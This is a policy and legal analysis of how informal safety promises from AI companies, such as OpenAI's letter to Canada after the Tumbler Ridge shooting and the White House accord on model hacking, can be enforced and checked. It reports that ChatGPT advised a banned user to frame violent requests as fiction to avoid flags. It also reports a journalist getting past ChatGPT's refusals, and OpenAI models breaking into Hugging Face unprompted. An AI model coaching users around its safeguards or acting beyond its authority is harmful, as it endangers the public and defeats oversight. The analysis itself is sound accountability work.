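The most important requirement is a law that plausibly covers the harm. When OpenAI stayed silent about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, it broke no reporting duty that a Canadian regulator could have based a settlement on. The White House had a stronger legal basis, since breaking into a computer system is already illegal. It is uncertain whether computer crime laws cover a model acting without instructions, but the Irish and Italian regulators obtained binding promises while similar questions about their own laws were unresolved.

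## What can be done when an informal promise is broken

If OpenAI never sets up the contact points with Canadian police that O'Leary promised in February, the Canadian government would have to find a remedy in general law or carry out its threat to legislate. Italy's competition authority can reopen its case if DeepSeek breaks a commitment, but O'Leary's letter did not settle any case that a Canadian authority could reopen.

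### Is the letter a contract?

In most of Canada, as in England and the United States, a promise usually becomes a contract only if the parties meant to create a legal obligation, each gave something in exchange, and the terms are definite enough for a judge to apply.

A court would probably find that O'Leary did not intend his letter to be legally binding. Courts presume that businesses intend their commercial agreements to be binding, but a letter to a minister about public safety is not a commercial agreement, and O'Leary specified no consequence for a breach. The signatories of the White House accord would have an even easier defence, since the president called it "morally binding".

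OpenAI also received nothing that a court would recognise in exchange for its promises, because Solomon replied to its letter by asking for more detail and ruling nothing out. He could not have offered much, because a minister cannot bind Parliament not to pass a law. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did give something when they restored access to Grok, but Musk's companies could argue that officials were using a public power, which the officials remained free to use again, rather than making a bargain.

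Some of the terms, such as the promise of police contact points, are definite enough for a judge to apply, but most are not.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. Canadian courts have traditionally allowed that argument only as a defence, so the government could not sue on it. Even a valid contract might achieve little, because damages compensate the party that received the promise. If a company fails to provide a promised contact point, the Canadian treasury loses almost nothing, and the people the contact point might have protected are not parties to the contract.

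OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California passes these tests much more easily, because both sides signed it, each gave something, and the text names a court for disputes.

### A broken promise as a deceptive practice

Consumer protection law can apply to a broken promise even without a contract. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do (FTC, 1983). Its policy statement on deception lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices that have counted as deceptive.

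*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023), by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. Its best precedents concern Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes under which American companies agreed to follow European privacy principles when they moved personal data to the United States. The FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. The firm concedes that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" give AI companies some latitude, but answers that the FTC considers the overall impression given to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer".

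The precedents fit promises about what a company is doing now better than promises about what it will do later. If a company claims to follow a set of principles, an investigator can show that the claim is false. O'Leary mostly described steps OpenAI would take later and gave no dates, so the company could reply that it was still working on those steps.

She also wrote to a minister, whereas section 5 protects consumers. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the FTC has warned companies that sell access to AI models to honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", but a commitment to a government is not obviously a commitment to customers. OpenAI's public safety policy of April 2026 is a better basis for a case than the letter because it repeats several of the same points, such as local crisis resources, to current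 and prospective ChatGPT users.

Materiality may be the easiest part to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety matter to consumers. A parent might well choose a chatbot because it directs distressed teenagers to a local helpline. It is less clear that people choose one because its maker reports other users to the police.

The hacking clause of the White House accord is a stronger candidate for a deception case. The six companies said publicly that they would ensure their models do not break into systems in unintended ways, and a business that runs an AI agent on its own network has good reason to care about that promise. President Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would police AI, but the commission confirmed the day after the signing that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others since that summer over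 risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what their own staff knew, as a deception case requires.

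The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act under section 5. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek civil penalties if the company then breaks the order. A successful case would make an informal promise binding, but only after the company had broken it.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, an AI writing service that it accused of helping people produce fake reviews. A year later, under a chairman who had dissented from the settlement, the FTC set the order aside because the complaint had not shown a violation of section 5, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Kelley Drye notes that state consumer laws are almost identical to the FTC's, so state attorneys general could step in if the FTC stopped pursuing these cases.

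Canada's Competition Act has a similar rule against false or misleading statements to the public. The statement must be misleading in a material respect and must promote a product or "any business interest". The Competition Bureau, which enforces the rule, does not have to prove that anyone was misled. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay a penalty of C$9 million after the bureau concluded that the company had made misleading claims about privacy. Since June 2025, private parties have also been able to ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring such cases.

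OpenAI would probably reply that O'Leary was answering a minister, not promoting anything. The bureau could argue that she was protecting the company's Canadian business from regulation, which is a business interest in the ordinary sense. Nobody can be confident how the tribunal would rule.

Under either statute, a company can limit its legal risk by announcing that it has dropped a promise, because customers can't be misled about a safeguard once the company has clearly told them it no longer exists. Deception law can therefore stop a company from abandoning a promise secretly, but it is much less useful when the company does so openly.

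### What an injured person could claim

A person hurt by a dangerous user whom OpenAI failed to report would most likely sue for negligence. The claimant would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

A duty of care is the hardest part to establish, because common-law courts seldom require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime. One exception concerns promises. Under a widely followed American rule, someone who undertakes to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increased the danger or if the harm resulted from reliance on the undertaking. Canadian courts also consider what a defendant undertook to do and whether anyone reasonably relied on it.

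Few victims will have read a letter from OpenAI to a minister or relied on it, but a claimant could argue that the government relied on it on their behalf. If ministers left a reporting duty out of a bill because OpenAI had promised to report dangerous users, and OpenAI then didn't, the promise left the public worse off than no promise. This argument is untested for chatbots, and a judge might hesitate to let a minister's drafting decisions create a private duty.

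The letter could help even a claimant who bases the duty on something else, such as the company's knowledge of a particular threat. A company that has described a precaution in writing cannot easily say later that the precaution was impractical. American courts generally do not let claimants use safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, but that rule would not protect OpenAI from a claim about an injury that happened after the promise.

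Causation would remain difficult to prove, because a claimant would need to show that police would have acted on a referral and that their action would probably have prevented the attack. Such claims may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, which give claimants less to rely on.

### Carrying out the threat

The government could also carry out its original threat. The Southeast Asian governments can block Grok again. Canada threatened legislation, but a new statute would normally apply only to later conduct, and probably to every company above a certain size. It would prevent some future failures but would not penalize OpenAI for breaking its promise.

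OpenAI might not even object to a law, since it would also bind competitors, and Altman had already agreed to help British Columbia develop recommendations for a reporting duty. Canada's threat to legislate was most effective while OpenAI feared a badly drafted law. The White House's threat is even weaker because President Trump opposes legislation.

### When keeping a promise pays

Every one of these remedies depends on somebody discovering the breach, and none is certain to follow. A simple model shows how the two uncertainties combine. A company that thinks only about money keeps a promise when

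C < p × L

where C is the yearly cost of keeping it, p is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and L is what the company loses if they do. The loss can be divided further:

L = (q × B) + R

Here q is the chance that a discovered breach leads to a new law, B is what that law would cost the company, and R is the damage to its reputation and sales.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that reviewing flagged conversations as promised costs a company $6 million a year, and that a new law would cost it $40 million. Just after a shooting, journalists and ministers are watching closely, so a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered. Discovery would cause a scandal costing $10 million and create a 40% chance of the law, for an expected loss of $26 million. The expected loss from a breach is half of that, or $13 million, which is more than the $6 million cost of the reviews,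 so the company keeps its promise.

| Situation (invented figures) | Chance of discovery (p) | Chance of a law (q) | Reputational loss (R) | Total loss if discovered (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Worth paying $6m to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the incident | 50% | 40% | $10m | $26m | $13m | Yes |
| A year later | 20% | 10% | $4m | $8m | $1.6m | No |
| A year later, with outside inspections | 90% | 10% | $4m | $8m | $7.2m | Yes |
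| A year later, with a fixed fine of $25m | 20% | 10% | $4m | $33m | $6.6m | Yes |

A year later, reporters have moved on, the bill has stalled, and a new breach would get a short article. The expected loss has fallen to $1.6 million, although the promise and the cost of keeping it are the same. With these figures, the lower chance of detection would be enough by itself to change the company's decision, since 20% of the original $26 million is only $5.2 million. A weaker threat of legislation would not be enough, since the expected loss would still be $7 million if the other figures were unchanged.

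Either regular inspections or a fixed fine would make compliance worthwhile again, but the inspections must be reliable. If a discovered breach costs the company only $8 million, outsiders have to catch at least three out of four breaches before the company gains by complying.

Under the model, promises that cost little to keep are likely to last longer. A police contact point costs something to set up but little to maintain, so a company has little reason to close it. Careful human review costs money every week, and a company can cut it gradually without telling anyone.

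Real companies are more complicated than this. Some executives and staff want to prevent harm for its own sake, and an employee who objects to a broken promise may tell a reporter, which raises the chance of discovery. A company must also consider that its breach could contribute to another shooting, in which case discovery would be nearly certain and the loss far larger than in the table. That fear makes a company more likely to keep the promises most closely connected to preventing a repeat of the original disaster, but it has little effect on a promise to publish a report.

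### Government by threat and by deal

Legal scholars debated informal pressure on companies long before chatbots. Most treated threats as a way to evade proper rulemaking procedures. In *Agency Threats*, Tim Wu (2011) defended them for fast-changing industries, where the facts are "highly unclear and evolving". He argued that a formal rule in those conditions can fix an early guess in law for years, while doing nothing gives up public oversight at a critical time. A threat lets officials influence the industry while they learn. Wu thought threats were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

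Wu's argument supports asking for promises after a new kind of AI failure. It resembles Solomon's explanation that he needed good information to make good law. But it also implies a time limit, because uncertainty becomes a weaker reason to rely on promises as officials learn more. If Canada still relied on OpenAI's letter after its AI Safety Institute had studied the company's protocols, Wu's argument would do little to justify that choice.

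Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replied that Wu had offered a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops or use emergency rule-making. He also used one of Wu's own examples against him. In 2004 Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, announced four "Internet Freedoms" in a speech. The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and settled for a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 without establishing that the company had broken any law. When the much larger Comcast challenged a similar action, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the commission had lacked the authority. On Brito's account, an informal rule can last until a company with the money and motive to fight it does so. All the companies that signed the White House accord have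 enough money for such a challenge.

*Regulation by Deal*, by Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, examines how the US government rescued banks and insurers in 2008. The government's team, staffed largely by investment bankers, pushed its legal authority to the limit in "an ad hoc series of deals" and sought comprehensive legislation only afterwards, according to the abstract quoted in *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*. Davidoff and Zaring argue that dealmakers often care more about closing the current deal than about the long term or consistency with the last one.

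That predicts uneven terms, and the agreements of 2026 have them. Canada obtained promises from OpenAI but not from its competitors, and three neighbouring governments accepted different assurances about the same chatbot. It also predicts that officials will lose interest after the announcement, just when the company's incentive to comply begins to fall. But the comparison with 2008 is limited, because the government was putting public money into those companies and got contracts in return, while Canada and the White House got no comparable legal rights from the AI companies. Davidoff (2023) considers whether such deals could become an ordinary way of making policy under a president who promises to be "dealmaker in chief", and looks for useful constraints on them.

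In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions for regulators to use after a breach. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company keeps refusing to cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking its licence. The regulator moves back down when the company improves. Most cases should end near the base, because companies can see that harsher sanctions would follow.

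The enforcement pyramid theory predicts trouble when a government has no moderate penalties between persuasion and its most severe sanctions. On this view, a modest penalty that officials would impose is more useful than a drastic one they would not. Malaysia went from formal notices to blocking Grok, and if X later breaks a minor promise, another block may be too severe to use. Canadian ministers could express disappointment or ask Parliament for a law, but they had no option to impose a fine. The White House accord relies on persuasion alone.

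Evidence suggests that pressure changes what companies do. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) reviews studies of industries, from American securities markets to Swedish textiles, where companies adopted voluntary measures under the threat of regulation. In environmental policy, researchers found that companies were more willing to make voluntary agreements where authorities were committed to enforcing existing law, which supports Ayres and Braithwaite. But much of this research concerns whether companies make promises, and judging by the model, keeping them for years is a separate problem.

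### The danger of too much pressure

A government strong enough to enforce an informal promise can also demand things that no legislature has authorised. Lakier (2026) points out that American officials can use the informal powers of their office to influence speech even when they cannot regulate it by law.

The main legal limit in the United States comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo supervised insurers in New York. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, two weeks after a school shooting, and raised technical violations of insurance law. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

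The court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use state power to make a private company punish or suppress views they dislike. The test is whether a reasonable person, seeing the conduct in context, would understand it as a threat of official action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Courts consider the official's authority and words, how the company reacted, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

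The ruling leaves governments plenty of room to bargain over safety. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a concurring opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since all law enforcement involves some coercion. Pressing a company to stop its models from hacking other people's computers suppresses nobody's opinions. Image generators are a harder case. The Philippine cybercrime centre said xAI had agreed to remove all pornography from Grok. If an American official used threats to get the same result, xAI could object that the First Amendment protects much adult material. Its argument would be far weaker for sexual images of children or fake sexual images of real people.

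Police referrals raise a different constitutional problem. Canada and the United States both restrict searches by the state, but those restrictions generally don't apply to a company that reads its own records on its own initiative. If ministers pressed OpenAI into searching a year of conversations for the police, a user charged as a result could argue that the company had acted as the state's agent and that the court should exclude the evidence. That argument would be harder to win if the search rested on a clear statute with proper safeguards rather than on an undertaking obtained on a video call.

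The FTC's recent conduct shows that enforcement can closely resemble coercion. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" by AI systems, covering developers that alter their models' answers to comply with state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, examined what the major developers tell their customers and concluded that the commission might have no viable deception case under the proposal. The center's *The New Jawboning* (2026) accuses the administration of redirecting coercion over speech towards companies such as Apple and the credit-card networks, sometimes through letters warning of possible deceptive practices. The FTC is the agency best placed to punish a broken safety promise, but it could use the same power to influence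 what chatbots tell people about politics. A company facing demands about its security incidents might concede on its models' answers in the hope of better treatment.

*Vullo* offers only limited protection against such pressure. The Supreme Court allowed the NRA to continue its suit but left open whether Vullo was immune from paying damages, and an appeals court dismissed the case in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Álvarez Ugarte adds that companies rarely sue over such pressure and that courts outside the United States have not treated threats of regulation as a constitutional problem. He proposes that regulators and companies disclose more of their routine communications, because courts cannot judge threats that remain private.

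## Reporting and checking whether promises are kept

A government can act on a broken promise only if it finds out about the breach. The promise must be specific enough for a breach to be identifiable, and someone who understands the evidence must be able to see it. Without access, even an expert can only guess. Somebody in authority must then respond to the findings, which need to be published because people outside the minister's office have no reason to act on criticism they haven't seen.

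In 2026, the process of checking promises failed at several points. Malaysia's regulator accepted "additional preventive and security measures" from X without describing them publicly, so outsiders would not know what to test. British Columbia wanted to see the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, but OpenAI refused to share it. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, but they are choosing the auditors themselves. Canada's federal government got further because it had someone to do the checking and some access, but it has not published a finding.

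### The Canadian AI Safety Institute's review

Accounts differ on what the Canadian AI Safety Institute was supposed to examine. After Solomon's call with Altman on 4 March, BetaKit reported that Solomon would send the institute OpenAI's promised report on its new detection systems. The news agency The Canadian Press reported that he would ask the institute to examine the company's model. On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols".

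The institute could test the model to learn how ChatGPT replies to somebody who talks about killing people. The report would give OpenAI's own description of how it finds dangerous users. The protocols are presumably the written rules that its reviewers follow, and an expert could judge from them whether the referral threshold is sensible. Solomon did not mention case files, but the institute would also need a sample of them, including cases that OpenAI decided not to refer, to learn whether reviewers apply the threshold properly.

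He made the April announcement at a Liberal Party convention in Montreal, where he said the institute was working on a report and promised that "we will get accountability". Eight months later, neither the institute's report nor OpenAI's appears to be public. Solomon may have received one or both. He had asked the institute to advise his office and can keep that advice private. Canadians therefore cannot tell whether the institute approved of OpenAI's rules, found fault with them or is still working on its report.

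Some secrecy is reasonable, because a dangerous user could study published criteria to learn what not to type, and because the RCMP was still investigating the shooting. But the institute could publish a summary that reveals no thresholds and states, for example, how many old cases it examined and how often it disagreed with OpenAI's decision.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is also an odd choice for part of the job. The federal government launched it in 2024 with C$50 million over five years and housed it in the industry department, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The institute describes its work as funding research, testing models with foreign counterparts and giving guidance on the risks of advanced systems. Those skills suit examining the model, but deciding whether a disturbing conversation justifies calling the police is closer to the work of a threat-assessment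 specialist. Because the institute is a research body, not a regulator, it needs OpenAI's cooperation to see anything the company keeps private.

With a legal mandate, regulators can judge a company against a legal standard and tell the public what they conclude, as Canada's privacy regulators did with OpenAI. The federal commissioner and three provincial counterparts jointly investigated whether ChatGPT's handling of personal information broke privacy law, and published their findings in May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* also covers OpenAI's response and its further commitments. The regulators had opened the investigation in 2023 and focused on ChatGPT's early models, so their findings largely concerned technology that OpenAI had since replaced.

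OpenAI has chosen to give some outsiders closer access. In November 2026 it began letting four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out arrangements for a secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. No comparable terms are public for the Canadian review. These assessments do not fill that gap, because OpenAI selected the assessors and did not list police referrals among their subjects.

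### What ministers knew when they accepted the promises

On 24 September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public account of what the Tumbler Ridge shooter and ChatGPT had written to each other. Mark Follman, who wrote it, told Vennavally-Rao that he had read "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. The article does not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), and OpenAI did not respond to the agency's questions about it.

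Follman reported that OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first account after she asked about mass killings at a famous shopping mall. She then opened the second account and told ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot explained what had triggered it and suggested presenting violent requests as fiction or hypotheticals so that she would "never get flagged again". It still refused some requests, but she got answers, including tactical advice, by repeating or rewording them. On the day of the attack, she asked what time of day earlier school shootings had happened.

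Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT interactions*, reported that Solomon's office said he was not previously aware of the specific conversations. When he and his colleagues negotiated in February and March, they had O'Leary's letter and whatever OpenAI had told them at the meetings. The letter described the two accounts in a few sentences and did not quote any of the conversations.

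If Follman's account is accurate, ministers were negotiating over only part of the failure. They treated OpenAI as a company that had failed to report a dangerous customer, but his article says ChatGPT also helped her. None of the five promises commits OpenAI to stopping ChatGPT from explaining how to get around its safeguards. The closest is O'Leary's general remark that models should respond appropriately to users "pursuing prohibited behavior".

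The detail about the mall also raises a doubt about the new referral threshold. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria because a user may not discuss a target, means and timing. A minister reading that would naturally assume that the June 2025 conversations had been too vague for the old test. But a user who names a real mall has named a target. Perhaps the reviewers thought she was writing fiction, or saw no sign of a date. Either explanation might be reasonable, but ministers would have wanted to hear it before accepting that the revised criteria had fixed the problem. Owen and Hayes add in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times in June, while O'Leary wrote only that they had "detected the account".

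Less is known about the second account. O'Leary attributed it to a failure to recognise a banned user and promised better detection. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged what Van Rootselaar wrote there, and the company declined to answer. If the systems flagged it and nobody acted, the fault lay with the reviewers, and catching more banned users who return would not fix it.

OpenAI had given the second account to the police before O'Leary wrote her letter, so it already had the account's conversations. That does not prove she had read them or that the company misled anyone. Solomon had said he was not asking for the conversations, and a company has good reason to be careful with evidence in a murder investigation. The RCMP told The Canadian Press that every company it sent a request to had complied, so investigators probably have the full record. But their job is to investigate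 the shootings, and nobody had asked them to advise ministers on whether OpenAI's promises addressed what had gone wrong.

Follman's account still calls for some caution, because he saw only portions of the history and chose what to quote, and Solomon would not discuss the details while the police were investigating. A fuller record might show more refusals or warnings, or it might look worse. Nine months after the promises, the public was still learning about the case from journalists. On 24 November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report alleging that ChatGPT had helped the shooter with 3D-printed weapon accessories.

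The articles drew a political response, which the institute's review had not. The same day, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. He did not make clear whether he meant a bill the government had already proposed or a new one.

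### Testing the products from outside

Anyone can check a promise about what a chatbot produces by using it. On 14 April 2026, the day Solomon described OpenAI's promises to the Senate, a journalist opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to plan a mass shooting. Mother Jones (2026) reported that ChatGPT resisted at first but, after some pushing, gave extensive advice on weapons and tactics in a conversation of about 20 minutes. Eventually the safeguards seemed to work again and it stopped helping.

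One conversation is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the safeguards could still fail badly almost seven weeks after the letter. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI broke a promise, because O'Leary had not promised that ChatGPT would refuse every such request. The test also covered only ChatGPT's replies, so it could not show whether a reviewer would have referred a real user to the police for writing the same things. Ministers cared most about the promise on these referrals.

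Testing Grok is easier because X had announced a specific restriction on editing pictures of real people. Reuters journalists tested it in early 2026, after that announcement, and still obtained sexualised images. Fontana and colleagues' figure of about 3%, for February and March, comes from ordinary users' public conversations with Grok rather than from requests the researchers wrote.

The two methods measure different things. Journalists who set out to defeat a safeguard choose difficult requests, so their success rate shows how well it works against people who are trying to get around it. The 3% is the share of public image conversations that ended in such a picture, which depends partly on what people asked for. If most users had stopped asking for undressed pictures of strangers by February, the figure would have fallen even if X had changed nothing. A regulator needs both kinds of evidence.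 It could write a fixed set of requests, using photographs of consenting adults, and run it every month. It would have to keep the set secret, or the company could block only those requests.

A test in which Grok refuses every request is strong evidence only if it includes many requests. If a tester makes 30 requests and Grok refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. With 300 refusals in a row, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Even a 1% failure rate could cause a great deal of harm on a service this large. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days at the height of the scandal. If the same demand returned and Grok met 1% of it, it would post about 18,000 such images over the same period.

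Outsiders cannot safely test for the most serious abuse, sexual images of children, because creating such images is a crime in most countries, even to find out whether an AI system will produce them. A government that wants evidence has to authorise a tester or rely on the company.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The most systematic check of AI companies' promises covers the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Although these commitments did not follow a specific incident, the check shows what outsiders can and cannot establish about any promise.

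Wang and colleagues applied their 30 indicators to all 16 companies that had signed. They accepted only documents the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company received one point for an indicator if those documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments and on differences in how much the companies had published.

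OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 4 points (13%). The average was 53% and the median 50%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, companies earned some of their points for things they would have done anyway.

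Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the 17% figure is consistent with the other results. The other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so all 16 together could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

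Companies averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented sharing non-public information on risks with the government. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because companies that make no image or sound models received the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

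OpenAI did not earn the point for empowering trust and safety teams, a point that looks more important after Tumbler Ridge. The indicator required a company to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection did so. OpenAI's score gave ministers a reason to ask, in February 2026, who at the company could overrule the people reviewing dangerous accounts. But the missing documentation did not cause management's decision, six months after the cut-off, not to call the police about Van Rootselaar.

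The method has limits that Wang and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A zero means they found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof, and a company that fully described its defences against theft would weaken them. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them, and they relied on the company's own description of those steps.

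The 53% average is better read as the share of the pledge that companies had documented. The share they had kept could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a report from each company, perhaps after six months, on what it did to meet each commitment and what it changed as a result. Under a six-month rule, OpenAI would have had to report to Canada in late August 2026, four weeks before Follman's article.

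### Why silence is weak evidence

Months without a reported breach are stronger evidence that the company has kept its word if outsiders would have been likely to notice one.

Suppose that companies make 100 similar promises and break 30 of them, and that outsiders discover one breach in five. They will then report 6 breaches. That leaves 94 promises about which nobody has heard anything bad, and the companies have broken 24 of those, or 26%. The silence has barely improved on the original 30%. In general,

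chance of a breach, given silence = x(1 − p) ÷ [x(1 − p) + (1 − x)]

where x is the chance of a breach before anyone looks and p is the chance that outsiders would discover and report one. The formula assumes that nobody reports a breach that did not happen.

| Chance that outsiders discover a breach (p) | Chance of a breach after silence, if it was 30% before |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
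| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

The figures are invented, but they help to sort the promises in O'Leary's letter. If OpenAI had never set up a contact point for the RCMP, the RCMP would know, and an official would probably mention it when the company was next in the news. The lack of complaints is therefore mildly reassuring. A lack of complaints about the referral criteria provides almost no reassurance, because if OpenAI went back to its stricter test, the only sign would be missing referrals, which the police cannot count. The June 2025 decision went unnoticed outside the company for eight months, until a newspaper reported it after eight people had died.

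Companies also differ in how hard they look for their own failures. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour by its models and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. A developer that disclosed none over the same period might have had safer models, poorer monitoring or more caution about legal risk. If journalists and ministers judge companies by the number of disclosures, they will punish the company that looks hardest and give its competitors a reason to look less. A legal duty to report incidents would weaken that incentive, but an authority would still have to check for unreported cases.

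## What the public and legislatures can see and influence

Outsiders can check a promise only if they know its terms. In 2026, most outsiders learned the terms only after a minister or president had settled them with a company, and sometimes the terms remained undisclosed even after that.

### Who took part in the talks

Canada's negotiations with OpenAI were fairly open by the standards of that year. OpenAI published its letter, and Solomon listed what he had asked of Altman. But four ministers and a parliamentary secretary represented the government at the first meeting, and O'Leary thanked them for a "frank discussion". Senators questioned Solomon about the terms on 14 April, almost six weeks after Altman had accepted them.

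The mayor of Tumbler Ridge joined British Columbia's call with Altman, which took place a day after the federal call. There is no sign that a bereaved family joined either call. The day after OpenAI's letter, Osman (2026) reported in *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols after Tumbler Ridge* that Solomon also planned to meet other AI companies.

O'Leary did not copy Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, on her letter, and Solomon did not mention him in his account of the talks. His absence is the most surprising one, because he was already investigating ChatGPT and the ministers were asking OpenAI to pass more of its users' conversations to the police.

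| Group | OpenAI and Canada | White House accord | US framework for testing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Senators questioned the minister afterwards | The House Speaker discussed the idea with Zuckerberg; Congress did not vote | Democrats were still asking for the text in October |
| People harmed | The mayor joined the provincial call | No known part | No known part |
| Users | No known part | No known part | No known part |
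| Privacy regulators | No known part | No known part | No known part |
| Rival companies | Meetings planned for afterwards | Six signed; the heads of some others attended the lunch | Large developers commented on a draft; accounts of smaller companies' role differ |

In Southeast Asia, officials described talks only with Musk's companies. The women whose photographs Grok had altered apparently had no say in which safeguards would be enough to restore access to Grok.

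### A framework the public cannot read

Anyone can read the White House accord, but the text of a related framework remains secret. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to write this voluntary framework for testing whether new AI models could carry out cyberattacks. He gave the order before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the framework is not a post-incident agreement. But it involves many of the same companies, and the break-ins made it more urgent.

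Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials had shown company staff the final version on 4 August but had not let them scan or photograph it. Companies that want to follow the framework therefore have to rely largely on memory.

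Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. Sources told Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) appeared on the day of the meeting, that it covers closed models, which developers do not release for others to run themselves. A covered model must also be "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Several officials would share the review, with no single agency in charge. The final version lacked a process for companies to report incidents publicly, although officials presented the framework only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

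Trump's order made the tests and the threshold for covered models classified, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is more a preference than a reason.

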